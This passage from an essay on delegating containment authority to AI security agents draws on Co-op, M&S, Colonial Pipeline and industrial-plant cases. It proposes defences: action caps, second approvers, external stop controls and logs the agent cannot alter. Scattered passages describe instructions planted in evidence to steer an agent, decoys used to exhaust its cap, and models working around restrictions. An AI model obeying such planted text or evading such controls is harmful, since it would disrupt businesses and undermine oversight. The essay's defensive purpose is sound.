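This model is crude, since each early isolation might slow the intruder and each uncontained machine might help them spread faster. But it suggests that, to keep up with a real attack, the cap has to be at least the speed of spread multiplied by the time a person takes to answer. With a staffed SOC that answers in five minutes, a cap of five would be enough. A company that can't tolerate 20 wrong isolations at night would do better to shorten the wait for an analyst than to accept a cap of five, which would only keep up with a slow attack.

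An intruder who knows about the cap can use it up with decoys and then start the real attack. The agent therefore has to page someone when it reaches the cap, rather than leave the remaining alerts queued until the next hour.

A cap on the number of actions also treats all accounts alike. In Enriquez's test, a cap of five would have kept 13 of the 18 accounts working, but if the domain administrator's account had been among the five, nobody might have been able to restore the others. Administrator accounts need a separate, much lower cap, such as one account before a person has to approve any more. The system that carries out the actions should count them, because an intruder who controls the agent could alter a count the agent keeps.

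### Emergency accounts

An emergency account is an administrator account that staff use only when the normal ones fail, and that no automatic responder may disable. With an emergency account, someone could have logged in to Enriquez's test network and re-enabled the other accounts.

The drawback is that the company's automatic defenses can't stop an intruder who steals one of these excluded accounts. It is therefore safer to keep very few of them, perhaps two in case one fails. Staff can store the credentials offline, for example in a safe, and set an alert to page several people whenever anyone logs in with them. Legitimate use is rare, so the alert would produce few false alarms.

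Excluding every administrator from automatic containment would give up too much protection, even though it would be simpler. If the educational institution in Microsoft's ransomware case had done this, Defender couldn't have contained the domain administrator's account that the attacker started with.

An emergency account also has to keep working during the failure it is meant for. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *Stryker Corporation Partner and Customer Connections to the Stryker Environment* (2026) lists Stryker's Entra ID environment among the systems the attack affected. If the only emergency account is in the login service that the intruder has taken over, it may be useless. A separate local account on the most important servers avoids this, but technicians have to maintain it and practice using it.

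### A second approver for mass actions

After the Stryker attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged organizations to secure their device-management systems. According to ExecutiveGov, its advice included requiring a second administrator's approval for high-risk actions such as wiping devices and changing configurations. Intune already has this feature, and Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran linked wiper attack* recommends turning it on.

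If a mass wipe requires a second approver, an intruder who has stolen one administrator's login can request the wipe but can't carry it out. This protection fails if the intruder has two administrators' logins, or one that can create a second administrator or turn off the requirement, so those changes need a second approver too.

The delay does little harm when wiping computers, because a company almost never needs to erase thousands of them within minutes. Isolating them already stops the attack from spreading. But the same delay before a mass isolation could let ransomware finish encrypting files. A reasonable compromise is to require two people to approve any mass wipe, at any hour, and one person to approve isolations above the cap.

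Requiring a second approver also takes more staff. A small company may have only one administrator, or two who are both asleep at night. If they share a password to get around the problem, one person can give both approvals. Letting another AI agent give the second approval would be faster, but the same planted evidence could mislead both agents.

### A narrow identity for each workflow

An agent's permissions determine how much an intruder gains by compromising it. If the agent that cleans up phishing emails has an identity that can only delete mail, an intruder can't use it to disable an account, whether by stealing its credential or by planting an instruction. For this reason, the Security Autonomy Matrix calls for a separate identity for each workflow. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity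 agency, recommended separate identities and limited privileges for AI agents two weeks before the Binance theft.

The same principle applies to the people who run the tools. SRA passes on Health-ISAC's recommendation that companies use specialized administrator roles instead of Global Administrator wherever possible. Someone who manages phones in one country then can't wipe laptops in another, and neither can an attacker who steals that person's login.

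Narrow identities are tedious to maintain. A company with 12 workflows has 12 sets of credentials to store, rotate and assign to an owner, and a mistake in rotating any of them could stop the workflow that depends on it. If all 12 are on one server, an intruder who takes over that server gets them all anyway. Narrow permissions also make it harder to respond to an attack that crosses workflows. The phishing agent might find that a stolen account is sending the emails, but it would have to send a request to another workflow to disable the account, and that workflow has to check the evidence itself instead of relying on the request.

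This inconvenience creates pressure to grant more access than a job needs. Binance co-CEO Yi He said in November that the exchange had loosened some permissions during its AI push that year and would now restrict employees to the information their jobs require, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). That report doesn't connect the loosened permissions to the theft, though Segal listed an overly broad deployment permission as one of the steps in the attack.

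### A stop control outside the agent's reach

Staff need to be able to stop an agent that is doing damage without relying on the agent to comply. A stop button in the agent's own console may fail if an intruder controls the console. Instructing the agent to stop is less reliable still, because models sometimes work around restrictions even when no attacker is involved. Like the agent's other limits, the stop control belongs in the directory and the EDR service, which can block every request made under the agent's identity.

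Cancelling the agent's credentials isn't always enough, because an access token already issued may keep working for an hour. An agent that isolates one workstation a minute could cut off 60 more in that time. Makhana Mornings suggests a drill to test whether revoking an account ends its access everywhere. A company could run the same drill on its agents every few months and time how long their access lasts after it is revoked.

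The people authorized to use the stop control also need access to it when the agent has disabled their regular accounts, which is another use for the emergency accounts.

An intruder would also want to use the stop control, because it turns off the defense. A company should probably still let any on-call analyst stop the agent, page the whole team when someone does, and require two people to restart it. If only one or two senior people could stop it, a runaway agent might continue while staff try to reach them. While the agent is off, a simple playbook with its own identity can keep isolating workstations on the clearest alerts. Existing isolations should stay in place until somebody reviews them, since some of those computers may really be compromised.

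### Logs the agent can't alter

After an intruder uses a security agent in an attack, investigators need to know which of the agent's actions were correct, which were mistakes and which the intruder ordered. Stryker's attacker hid activity while inside the company's systems, and an intruder who controlled a security agent would have good reason to do the same. The agent should therefore be able to add log entries but not change or delete them, and the log should be on a system with different administrators. The directory and the EDR service can keep their own records of each request, so that investigators can find false entries from the agent by comparing the records.

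For each action, a useful log records the evidence the agent read, the identity it used, what it changed and who approved the change. The evidence matters most when an attacker has planted instructions in it, because without the original text an investigator would see only that the agent decided to isolate a healthy server.

That evidence includes private information from emails and documents, so Lee advises companies to limit what they log, how long they keep it and who can read it. A short retention period protects employees' privacy better, but the Binance attackers started five months before the theft, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost its records of how a similar attack began.

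A complete log also preserves whatever the intruder wrote, including any planted instructions. If the company later has another language model review the log, that model will read them too, so it should have permission to read and report but not to change anything.

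## Co-op and Marks and Spencer in 2025, and who may disconnect a business

In April 2025, intruders hacked two British retailers eight days apart, and employees at both companies disconnected some systems to limit the damage. The Co-operative Group (Co-op) owns more than 2,000 grocery stores and 800 funeral homes, and Marks and Spencer (M&S) sells food and clothing. People made the major decisions at both companies, so neither case tests a security agent. The cases are still useful because they show what containment costs at its largest scale, when one department's action stops the work of several others.

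### How the two shutdowns unfolded

Executives from both companies testified to Parliament that July. According to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), someone impersonated a Co-op employee on Friday, April 25, answered the security questions and got the employee's account reset. About an hour later, the intruder began misusing the account. Within minutes, Co-op's defenses automatically restricted it and alerted staff. The staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts, and on Sunday they restricted remote access to the company's systems.

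Rob Elsey, Co-op's chief digital information officer, said that step had a minor effect. Co-op's general counsel, Dominic Kendal-Ward, told the same hearing that everyone in the legal services business logged in through the methods Elsey's team had locked down. That business had to stop taking new clients and prioritise its most urgent cases. Butler (2025), in *Co-op shuts some IT systems after attempted cyber-attack*, reported that, according to a letter to staff on Tuesday, Co-op had also withdrawn some services for store teams.

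On Thursday, software inside the network began trying to reach an attacker's website, a step that often comes just before ransomware. Co-op's defenses blocked the addresses on their list of known threats. But Elsey's team was seeing about 4,000 contacts a minute and couldn't be sure the list was complete, so it paused all communication in that zone of the network. The team then found that the intruders had reached several of the main controllers. It kept the block on for about a week and rebuilt roughly 40 important systems.

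M&S took longer to notice its intruders. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that they got in on April 17, also through impersonation, and that M&S discovered them late in the afternoon of April 19, the Saturday of Easter weekend. The crisis team met at 10 that night. M&S also shut down systems to defend itself, though its witnesses didn't say who gave the order.

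| | Co-op | M&S |
|---|---|---|
| Time from entry to discovery | About an hour | Two days |
| Who acted | Automatic account block, then Elsey's team | Crisis team, from the evening of discovery |
| What stopped | Normal ordering for stores, depot systems, new legal work | Online orders, access to stock systems |
| What kept working | Stores, payments, online sales | Stores |
| Recovery | Service back after about 14 days | Online orders back after nearly seven weeks, other systems months later |
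| Estimated lost profit | £107 million | £300 million before insurance |

The seven-week figure comes from Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025). Co-op (2026) attributes its £107 million to restricting its own systems, with £86 million in lost margin and £21 million in one-off costs. It also lost an estimated £285 million in revenue, nearly 40% more than its earlier guidance, according to The Stack's *Co-Op CEO makes a hasty exit as cyberattack loss hits £285m* (2026). Co-op had chosen not to insure against this kind of attack.

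M&S had doubled its insurance cover the year before and received £100 million. Even with that money, its adjusted profit fell from £881.1 million to £671.4 million, according to M&S's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026). The adjusted figure excludes another £131.3 million in direct incident costs, mostly for systems response and recovery. The attack caused only part of the fall, since M&S also paid new charges that year.

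### What disconnecting early achieved

In a popular account, Co-op disconnected its systems in time, while M&S had systems encrypted. The BBC's *'They yanked their own plug'* lends some support to the claim about Co-op. It reports that a group claiming both attacks complained that Co-op's staff had taken systems offline before it could deploy ransomware. Criminals are unreliable sources, but the group had little reason to invent its own failure.

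The second half is less certain. The BBC reported that outside experts believed M&S was dealing with ransomware, and Norman named DragonForce, a ransomware operation, as one of the parties involved. None of the M&S witnesses said that attackers had encrypted its systems. Norman did say that M&S's own shutdown was part of why the attack hurt the business so much. Both companies therefore caused some of their own disruption, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of shutting systems down.

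Other differences could explain Co-op's faster recovery. Co-op discovered its intruder much sooner. Its payment systems and online business were on separate parts of the network, while M&S had old, interconnected systems that an intruder could move through more easily. M&S also sold a third of its clothing and home goods online, so losing its website was especially expensive.

Co-op's shutdown also came too late to protect its data. Its chief executive later confirmed that the intruders had stolen data on all 6.5 million members, according to The Grocer's *Every Co-op member’s data was stolen, CEO confirms*. Co-op paused the whole zone nearly a week after the first account was blocked. Pausing it on the first evening might have prevented some of the theft, but the evidence at that point was a misused employee account, and few companies would stop supplying their shops over that.

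The earlier cost formulas don't quite fit this decision, because they treat a correct containment as free. That is close enough for a laptop, but disconnecting a food distribution network is expensive even when the attack is real. Let *L* be the loss if nobody disconnects and the attack succeeds, *K* the total cost if the company disconnects and stops it, and *F* the cost of disconnecting over a false alarm. With *p* as the chance that the attack is real, disconnecting is the better choice when

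*p*(*L* − *K*) > (1 − *p*)*F*

As a rough illustration, let *L* be M&S's £300 million loss and *K* be Co-op's £107 million. If a false alarm cost as much as Co-op's real shutdown, the company should disconnect only if the chance of a real attack were above 36%. Norman estimated that each week without online sales cost M&S about £10 million in profit. If a false alarm cost only that much, the threshold would fall to about 3%. These percentages are too rough to serve as a policy, because the figures come from two different companies and M&S's loss includes the effects of its own shutdown. Still, the gap between them suggests that a company able to rule out an attack and reconnect quickly can justify disconnecting on much weaker evidence.

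Reconnecting after a real attack is slow because staff first have to establish that the systems behind the network link are clean, even though switching the link back on takes seconds. M&S initially required everyone working on its systems to do so from inside a protected data center, which was safer but slower than using contractors around the world.

### Why the people who see the attack often can't stop it

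Security professionals disagree about whether shutting systems down is good practice. Jen Ellis of the Ransomware Task Force told the BBC that Co-op seemed to have made a good call, accepting immediate disruption to avoid a longer one. In Computer Weekly's *Pulling the plug*, Rafal Los of the security company ExtraHop said he would fire a CISO who had to shut down the business over a security problem. He thinks it shows that the company failed to divide its network into parts that staff could shut down separately. In the same article, Tim Anderson of CyberCX also prefers to isolate particular systems but accepts that a wider shutdown sometimes works.

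Los has a point about preparation. Co-op could pause one zone because it had already separated that zone from its payment systems. But a CISO who expects to be fired for a shutdown has a strong reason to wait for certainty, and the delay helps the intruder. Paul Nguyen of the identity security company Permiso described the same fear on a smaller scale in CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*: if "you take down the CEO's email, you're worried about getting fired." He wants companies to give security teams more power to act. Permiso and several other companies quoted in the article sell security software, so the enthusiasm for automation there is partly marketing.

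The conflict arises partly from how companies measure their staff. Managers tend to judge the security team on breaches and the IT operations team on uptime, the share of time that systems are working. Suppose the security team gets an alert about credential theft on the payroll server at 2 a.m., four hours before a payroll run. If security isolates the server and the alert is false, operations has to explain why nobody got paid, but if operations refuses to allow the isolation and the alert is real, security has to explain the breach. Either team can make a decision that is reasonable by its own measure but leaves the company worse off.

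Hutchins writes on MalwareTech that the security team often can't isolate the server until another department agrees. The whole process from alert to remediation (removing the intruder and closing the ways back in) can take days. In his experience, ransomware often strikes after the security operations center has declared a critical incident but before anyone has begun to fix it. Stolen passwords also stay active because changing them could interrupt the people or programs that use them.

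A faster investigation does little to shorten that kind of delay. Suppose the IT team in the earlier model of breakout times takes two hours to approve an isolation during the day. Then 99.4% of intruders have moved beyond the first machine before anyone isolates it if an analyst investigates for 20 minutes, and 98.8% have if an agent investigates for two. Such a company would gain far more from agreeing on the response in advance than from buying an agent to read its alerts.

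Hutchins draws on long experience and the executives in CRN give opinions, but neither source measures how often approval delays containment. In a LinkedIn poll by Computer Weekly's reporter, 55% of respondents called pulling the plug the best way to stop an attack, but the poll didn't establish who would have permission to do it. A company can get better evidence by timing its own approvals.

### Settling the argument before an attack

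Many IT departments use change control, in which an engineer proposes a change to a live system and colleagues review its risks and timing before approving it. This prevents many outages, but a weekly review meeting is too slow during an intrusion. ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, therefore has two faster routes. An emergency change gets a quick review from a small group. A standard change is a low-risk, well-understood procedure that reviewers approve in advance, so staff can repeat it without asking each time.

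Isolating an employee's workstation could be a standard change. The approved procedure would state which alerts justify isolation, how many machines it may affect, how to release them and whom to notify. An agent with standing authority, meaning advance permission for listed actions within stated limits, could then follow the procedure at L3 without bypassing the operations team. Isolating a payroll server would remain an emergency change. The two teams should review the approval whenever the vendor replaces the agent's model.

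The teams also need an agreed list of systems that no agent may isolate by itself. To write it, they have to know which systems depend on which. Norman advised other companies to keep a rigorous map of how systems connect, what each server hosts and who has access to it. Without such a map, a restriction that looks minor to technical staff could easily close most of a department, as happened with remote access at Co-op. Operations will probably want a long list, but an intruder is safer on any system that the agent can't isolate, so each one needs a substitute response, such as a partial block and a call to a named person.

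That person could be an on-call business owner, someone from the affected department who can judge how much harm an interruption would do. During the Co-op attack, the company had to give special attention to stores in the Scottish Highlands and on islands, where customers can't easily go to another shop. A logistics manager is more likely than a security analyst to know which depot serves those stores. But waiting for a business owner who doesn't answer the phone also causes delay, so the plan should specify who decides if there is no answer within, for example, ten minutes.

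The April 2025 NIST guide, SP 800-61 revision 3, supports much of this. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving everyone with a role in incident response the authority to carry out that role, which rules out making a SOC responsible for containment it can't perform. They also recommend considering operational, safety and reputational risks as well as security when making decisions during an incident, and note that asset owners may have valuable insight into priorities. The guide allows leadership to reserve the biggest decisions, but each organization has to define which those are.

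Joint exercises can test whether the arrangement works. Co-op's leaders had rehearsed this kind of attack and knew who would take which role, which Elsey said helped. Kendal-Ward found it most useful to have agreed beforehand how to make decisions, because nobody can predict which system an attack will hit. Norman said M&S's simulations were nothing like the intensity of the real attack. In PublicTechnology's *Co-op CEO* (2025), Shirine Khoury-Haq, then Co-op's chief executive, agreed that no drill can reproduce a live attack but still called drills invaluable.

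The companies also drew different lessons about working without computers. M&S's general counsel advised others to make sure they could run the business on pen and paper. Elsey considers that unsustainable and wants separate backup systems for the most important services. A better fallback reduces the harm from a mistaken disconnection. An exercise could test either plan by disconnecting a depot for a morning and counting how many orders still go out.

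### Who should own an agent's authority

An agent that isolates servers acts on the security team's evidence and changes the operations team's systems. The matrix calls for one accountable person, and there are several candidates:

- **The CISO** has the best view of the attack and can act fastest. But the CISO doesn't normally answer for lost sales, so a security team that owned the agent alone might isolate too readily.
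- **The head of IT operations** knows which systems depend on one another and has to restore them afterward. A manager judged on uptime might also set so many conditions that the agent almost never acts.
- **The business owner** answers for the lost sales. However, an intrusion can cross a dozen departments in an hour, and most of their managers can't judge how likely an alert is to be real.
- **An executive over both teams**, such as a chief information officer, answers for breaches and outages alike, and so has the most balanced incentives. This person is also the furthest from the technical details and may be asleep when the agent acts.

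If security and operations shared ownership, the two teams would have to negotiate, but either could block a decision, and each could blame the other after a mistake.

The executive is the best choice for any action that affects both teams. It matters less than it seems if the executive is asleep during an incident, because the owner sets the limits in advance and doesn't approve each isolation. Co-op offers some support for choosing the executive, since the technology chief whose team restricted the systems also appears to have been responsible for rebuilding them. For workstations, where mistakes do little harm, the CISO can reasonably own the authority alone.

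The other teams still need defined powers. Operations could control the list of protected systems, subject to the executive's review, and decide when a server is ready to reconnect. Either team should be able to reduce the agent's authority immediately, but expanding it should require both teams' agreement and the executive's signature. The executive can also judge both teams on the same two figures, the number of false containments and the time taken to contain real intruders. Being judged on containment time gives the operations manager a reason to approve the standard change, and being judged on false containments gives the CISO a reason to keep it narrow.

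## Colonial Pipeline and the limits on automated response in industrial plants

Unlike Co-op and M&S, which worked out how much to disconnect during the attacks, Colonial Pipeline had long let any employee stop work if they thought its systems were unsafe. On May 7, 2021, a control-room supervisor used that authority because of ransomware on the company's office computers. The 5,500-mile pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, stayed shut for five days.

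The supervisor wanted to protect the company's operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical systems such as pipelines, power plants and factory lines. If an agent isolates a pump controller by mistake, operators may be unable to see or relieve dangerous pressure.

### From a ransom note to a closed pipeline

The company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the US Senate a month later that an employee found the ransom note just before 5 a.m. (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021). The employee told the operations supervisor, who ordered the whole pipeline to stop. Staff began shutting it down at about 5:55 and confirmed by 6:10 that every line had stopped. Nobody knew yet how the intruders had got in or how far they had spread.

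The attackers had probably used an old remote-access profile that required only a password and that Colonial no longer intended to use. Gary Peters, chairman of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, said at a hearing that they stole nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours before locking the systems (*Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022, hearing transcript).

Restarting the pipeline took far longer than shutting it down. Colonial ran some local lines by hand within hours, but it didn't begin restarting the whole system until the evening of May 12. In the meantime, employees kept the pipes under pressure to make the restart quicker, and read the gauges in person because they couldn't see the OT systems. They also drove more than 29,000 miles along the route because at first they couldn't rule out a physical attack.

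Nearly 16,000 gas stations ran out of fuel, according to Senator Josh Hawley. Blount described people filling garbage bags with gasoline and fighting in line at the pumps.

### What a 1% chance justifies

Blount told the senators that even a 1% chance of intruders in the OT network made it worth shutting down the pipeline. By the time of the hearing, the security firm Mandiant had found no evidence that the intruders had reached that network.

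By the earlier formula for disconnecting a business, a 1% chance justifies stopping only if the net saving in a real attack is more than 99 times the cost of a needless stop.

If the harm from a closure were proportional to its length and an unnecessary one lasted five days, stopping would have to prevent as much harm as 495 days of closure to be justified. If staff could check the OT network and restart within an hour, that figure would fall to about four days, and a ruptured pipeline could easily do more harm than that. Blount's reasoning therefore supports a short precautionary stop much better than a long one.

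The supervisor couldn't have known at 5 a.m. which kind of stop this would be. The decision to stop also caused only part of the delay. Blount said Colonial had to repair critical office systems before it could run the pipeline safely, so the attack might have forced a closure anyway. He was defending his own company, but his account is plausible, and it suggests that keeping malware out of the OT network wouldn't have been enough to keep the fuel flowing.

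### Whether an agent should have held that authority

An agent could have ordered the shutdown as soon as it detected the ransomware. If staff had still needed 15 minutes to carry out the order, the pipeline would have stopped about 55 minutes sooner, a meaningful gain because it is nearly twice the average breakout time.

The main argument against letting an agent shut down the pipeline is the harm a single mistake could do. According to Blount, the whole pipeline had never been down before, except for a couple of hours during the change to the year 2000. An agent that wrongly stopped it once a decade would look extremely accurate in most tests, but would still cause complete shutdowns more often than the company had experienced them since 1962.

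An attacker could also exploit the agent. If the agent shut down the pipeline whenever it found a ransom note on an office computer, anyone who could plant a convincing fake could interrupt almost half of the East Coast's fuel supply without access to the OT network.

There are two reasons to trust about 950 employees, but not an agent, with this authority. First, a field worker who smells fuel or sees a leak has direct evidence of physical danger, while an agent monitoring office computers has only indirect evidence about the pipeline and has no data on the rest of the route unless somebody connects it to that information. Second, the employees are many separate observers, whereas copies of one agent can all make the same mistake.

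L1 is therefore the better level for a shutdown like Colonial's. The agent would call the control room with its evidence and recommend a shutdown, and the supervisor would decide. The same agent could have L3 authority to isolate office workstations. That authority might have helped Colonial more than the power to stop the pipeline, because the intruders spent two hours copying data before anyone saw the ransom note.

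### An office update that shut down a reactor

A response on the office side can stop a plant even if the agent has no authority over the plant. On March 7, 2008, an engineer installed a software update on a business computer at the Hatch nuclear power plant in Georgia. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) explains that the computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and that the update synchronized data between the two.

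When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the fuel rods and shut down the reactor, which stayed off for 48 hours. The plant's operator said the emergency systems had worked as designed and that nobody was in danger.

The engineer didn't know that restarting the business computer would affect the control system. Other technicians knew that the two networks could communicate in both directions, but they hadn't fixed this yet. Afterward, engineers physically removed the connections between the affected servers.

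No attack or security agent was involved, but agents also restart, patch and isolate computers. In an inventory, this machine would probably have looked like an ordinary office computer whose failure would affect only one or two users. Joe Weiss, a control-systems consultant, told Krebs that an unplanned shutdown costs a utility about $1 million a day in replacement power, so this one may have cost about $2 million. He was more concerned that every automatic shutdown relies on safety systems, which could fail.

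### Why plant equipment needs different treatment

The earlier catalog of response actions mostly covered lost work and lost data, but in a plant, losing a network connection can also mean losing control of equipment. Before a pipeline ruptured near Bellingham, Washington, in June 1999, a computer failure locked out the control room, and technicians couldn't relieve the pressure. Two children and an 18-year-old died. An agent that isolated the same control computer during an attack could leave operators in the same position, even if it was right that the computer was compromised.

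Some older devices also fail when they receive traffic they weren't designed for. In August 2006, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shut down a reactor by hand after two water pumps failed. Excessive traffic on the plant's internal network had locked up the pumps' controllers. The Register's *'Data storm' blamed for nuclear plant shutdown* (2007) reported that the traffic apparently came from another controller and that the network had no outside connection. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notice quoted by OODA Loop adds that a water-treatment controller failed at the same time.

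An agent that asks every controller on a network for its software version is only reading, but its requests could overload an old device. This weakens an assumption behind the Security Autonomy Matrix, that reading changes nothing. It is safer to give the agent a copy of the network's traffic, so that it can look for intruders without sending anything to the equipment. The agent learns less this way, because the copy contains little about devices that rarely communicate.

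Even a successful stop may not leave a plant safe. A safe state is a condition in which the process won't injure people or damage equipment, and it depends on the process:

| Process | What happens after a stop | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Conveyor belt | The load stays where it is | Usually very little |
| Fuel pipeline | Fuel remains in the pipe under pressure | Pressure readings and relief valves |
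| Nuclear reactor | The chain reaction ends, but the fuel still produces heat | Cooling |
| Chemical reaction that releases heat | The reaction may continue and overheat | Cooling and often stirring |

An agent can't infer the right way to stop a process just from knowing that a controller is compromised. If a hacked controller is cooling a chemical reaction, disconnecting it could be more dangerous than leaving it connected for ten minutes while operators switch to a backup. The person who knows this is usually a process engineer, who may not be on the security team.

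### Keeping security tools out of safety systems

Many hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, controllers and valves or switches that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Suppose the pressure in a tank must stay below 10 bar. The ordinary control system adjusts a valve to keep it at 7. If that system fails and the pressure reaches 10, the safety system detects this with its own sensor and shuts off the inflow with its own valve. Engineers separate the two systems so that one fault is less likely to disable both.

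A security tool can cause a needless shutdown, for example by blocking a sensor's messages, because the safety controller may treat their absence as a sign of danger. It can also prevent a necessary shutdown, for example by overloading the controller or quarantining software it needs. Failing to shut down is worse, and the fault may go unnoticed until the pressure rises.

A security agent shouldn't have permission to change anything in a safety system, even with an analyst's approval. An analyst can judge whether an alert looks real, but usually can't judge whether a safety controller will still work after a file is deleted from it. If an intruder reaches the safety system, plant engineers may need to stop the process under manual supervision before anyone cleans up.

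### Which rules are binding

The most directly relevant technical rule is in IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems. Security measures must not harm a plant's essential functions unless a risk assessment supports the measure. Essential functions are those that protect health, safety and the environment and keep the equipment available. Security measures also must not lock accounts that operators need for those functions, even temporarily. On an office network, disabling a suspicious user's account is one of the easier actions to delegate, but under this standard an agent couldn't disable the account that runs a control-room console. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

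NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82 revision 3, 2023) is voluntary guidance for private companies. It explains that plants have different priorities from offices, with human safety first, and that some routine office measures, such as restarting a machine, may be unacceptable when a process has to keep running. It also advises caution with active scanning.

Neither document is mainly about AI. Nine agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK addressed it in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). NSA (2025), one of the nine, released it on December 3 as an information sheet, so it doesn't bind operators. The risks CISA lists include AI bypassing safety processes and models of a plant drifting over time. Drift matters for security too, because as pumps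 wear out or engineers change a recipe, normal behavior may stop matching what a model learned, and an agent could mistake the difference for an attack.

The EU's AI Act, which is legally binding, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, logging and human oversight. But one of the act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the meaning of "safety component." An agent that only isolates hacked computers would therefore probably not be high-risk. One that could also stop a pump to prevent an explosion would have a second purpose, so its maker couldn't safely rely on the exclusion.

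The act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these high-risk requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category until December 2027 at the latest, so an operator needs to check which date is in force.

Weeks after the Colonial attack, the Transportation Security Administration required American pipeline operators to report cyberattacks and appoint a cybersecurity coordinator. A 2022 directive also requires covered operators to separate their networks so that OT can keep running safely if office systems are compromised.

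Another regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, proposed fining Colonial $846,300 in May 2022 for lacking a plan for manual operation. *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, a commentary by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, objects that the shutdown released no fuel and that the proposed penalty might have more to do with politics than with safety. The objection has some force, since running a complicated pipeline by hand could itself cause accidents. But without a practiced manual procedure, a company has fewer ways to recover from a mistaken disconnection. Blount told the senators that many of the people who once ran such systems by hand had retired.

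### Automatic isolation at the boundary

Within these limits, an agent can still do useful work at the boundary between office and plant networks. Many companies separate the two with firewalls and an intermediate zone, where the networks exchange data without connecting directly. The agent can end remote sessions from the office, block a supplier's remote access or, in a serious attack, close every connection between the networks. The plant's controllers can still communicate with one another and with the control room.

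Closing the boundary works only if the plant can run without the office network. Colonial's experience suggests that its pipeline could not do so for long. At Hatch, missing data triggered the shutdown. Automatically closing a connection could cause a similar shutdown if a safety or control system depends on data that crosses it. IEC 62443 requires essential functions to continue when the boundary closes. A company can test this during planned maintenance by disconnecting the networks for a few hours and recording what fails.

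If the plant passes this test, it is reasonable to delegate closing the boundary at L3 when there is strong evidence of an attack in the office network. The agent should alert the control room at the same time, because operators who lose a data feed without explanation may suspect an equipment fault. It should leave reconnection to plant staff and the security team together. A one-way gateway, which physically lets data leave the plant but not enter it, reduces the need for a quick decision, but engineers then need another way to send updates in.

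Hospitals have a similar problem. An infusion pump may keep delivering a drug after it loses its network connection, but a disconnected bedside monitor may stop sending alarms to the nurses' station. If an agent isolates an imaging machine during an emergency, a patient may wait longer for a diagnosis. It would be safer for the agent to block a medical device's internet access but keep its connection to the ward, and to leave complete isolation to someone who can check whether a patient is using the device.

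### Fast attacks on plants

Human approval may also take too long in a plant. In *Assume Autonomy*, Ferguson (2026) urges security leaders to reconsider authority and oversight before machines make decisions too quickly for humans to control. An AI intruder that had already learned how a plant works could change dozens of settings before a supervisor understood the first alarm. If those changes could cause an explosion, waiting for approval would put lives at risk.

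Plants already have safety instrumented systems, which respond quickly and automatically to many dangerous conditions. Such a system reacts to high pressure whether a hacker, a broken valve or a careless operator caused it. High pressure is usually much better evidence of danger than a suspicious login, so giving a security agent authority to stop the process would add a second automatic shutdown based on weaker evidence.

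However, safety systems protect only against hazards that engineers anticipated, and intruders can attack the safety systems too, as they did in 2017 when they tampered with safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Safety systems also do little against theft or ransomware. Acting quickly is therefore valuable, but the action has to suit the process. Suddenly closing a pipeline valve while fuel is flowing, for instance, can send a damaging surge of pressure through the pipe.

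Process engineers can prepare narrower responses that are fast and safe enough to run automatically. For example, if an unknown computer starts sending new instructions to a pump controller, a tested playbook could block that computer's connection while leaving the controller running and visible to operators. The engineers would first have to confirm that the controller tolerates an interrupted update, since an instruction cut off halfway might leave the pump in a worse condition than either the old or the new settings would.

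## Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and the value of a human veto

Air defenses, like a plant's safety systems, have to respond quickly, but their weapons kill people, so armies usually give someone the power to stop the software from firing. That veto failed twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three crew members, even though people were supervising the software both times.

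A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes two ways to run the battery. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

### Two aircraft that looked like missiles

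Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, the aircraft had just begun to descend when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

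The Patriot crew could see almost nothing that contradicted the software. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a failed power supply, which the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of identification query. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the US, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

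The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered types from around the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

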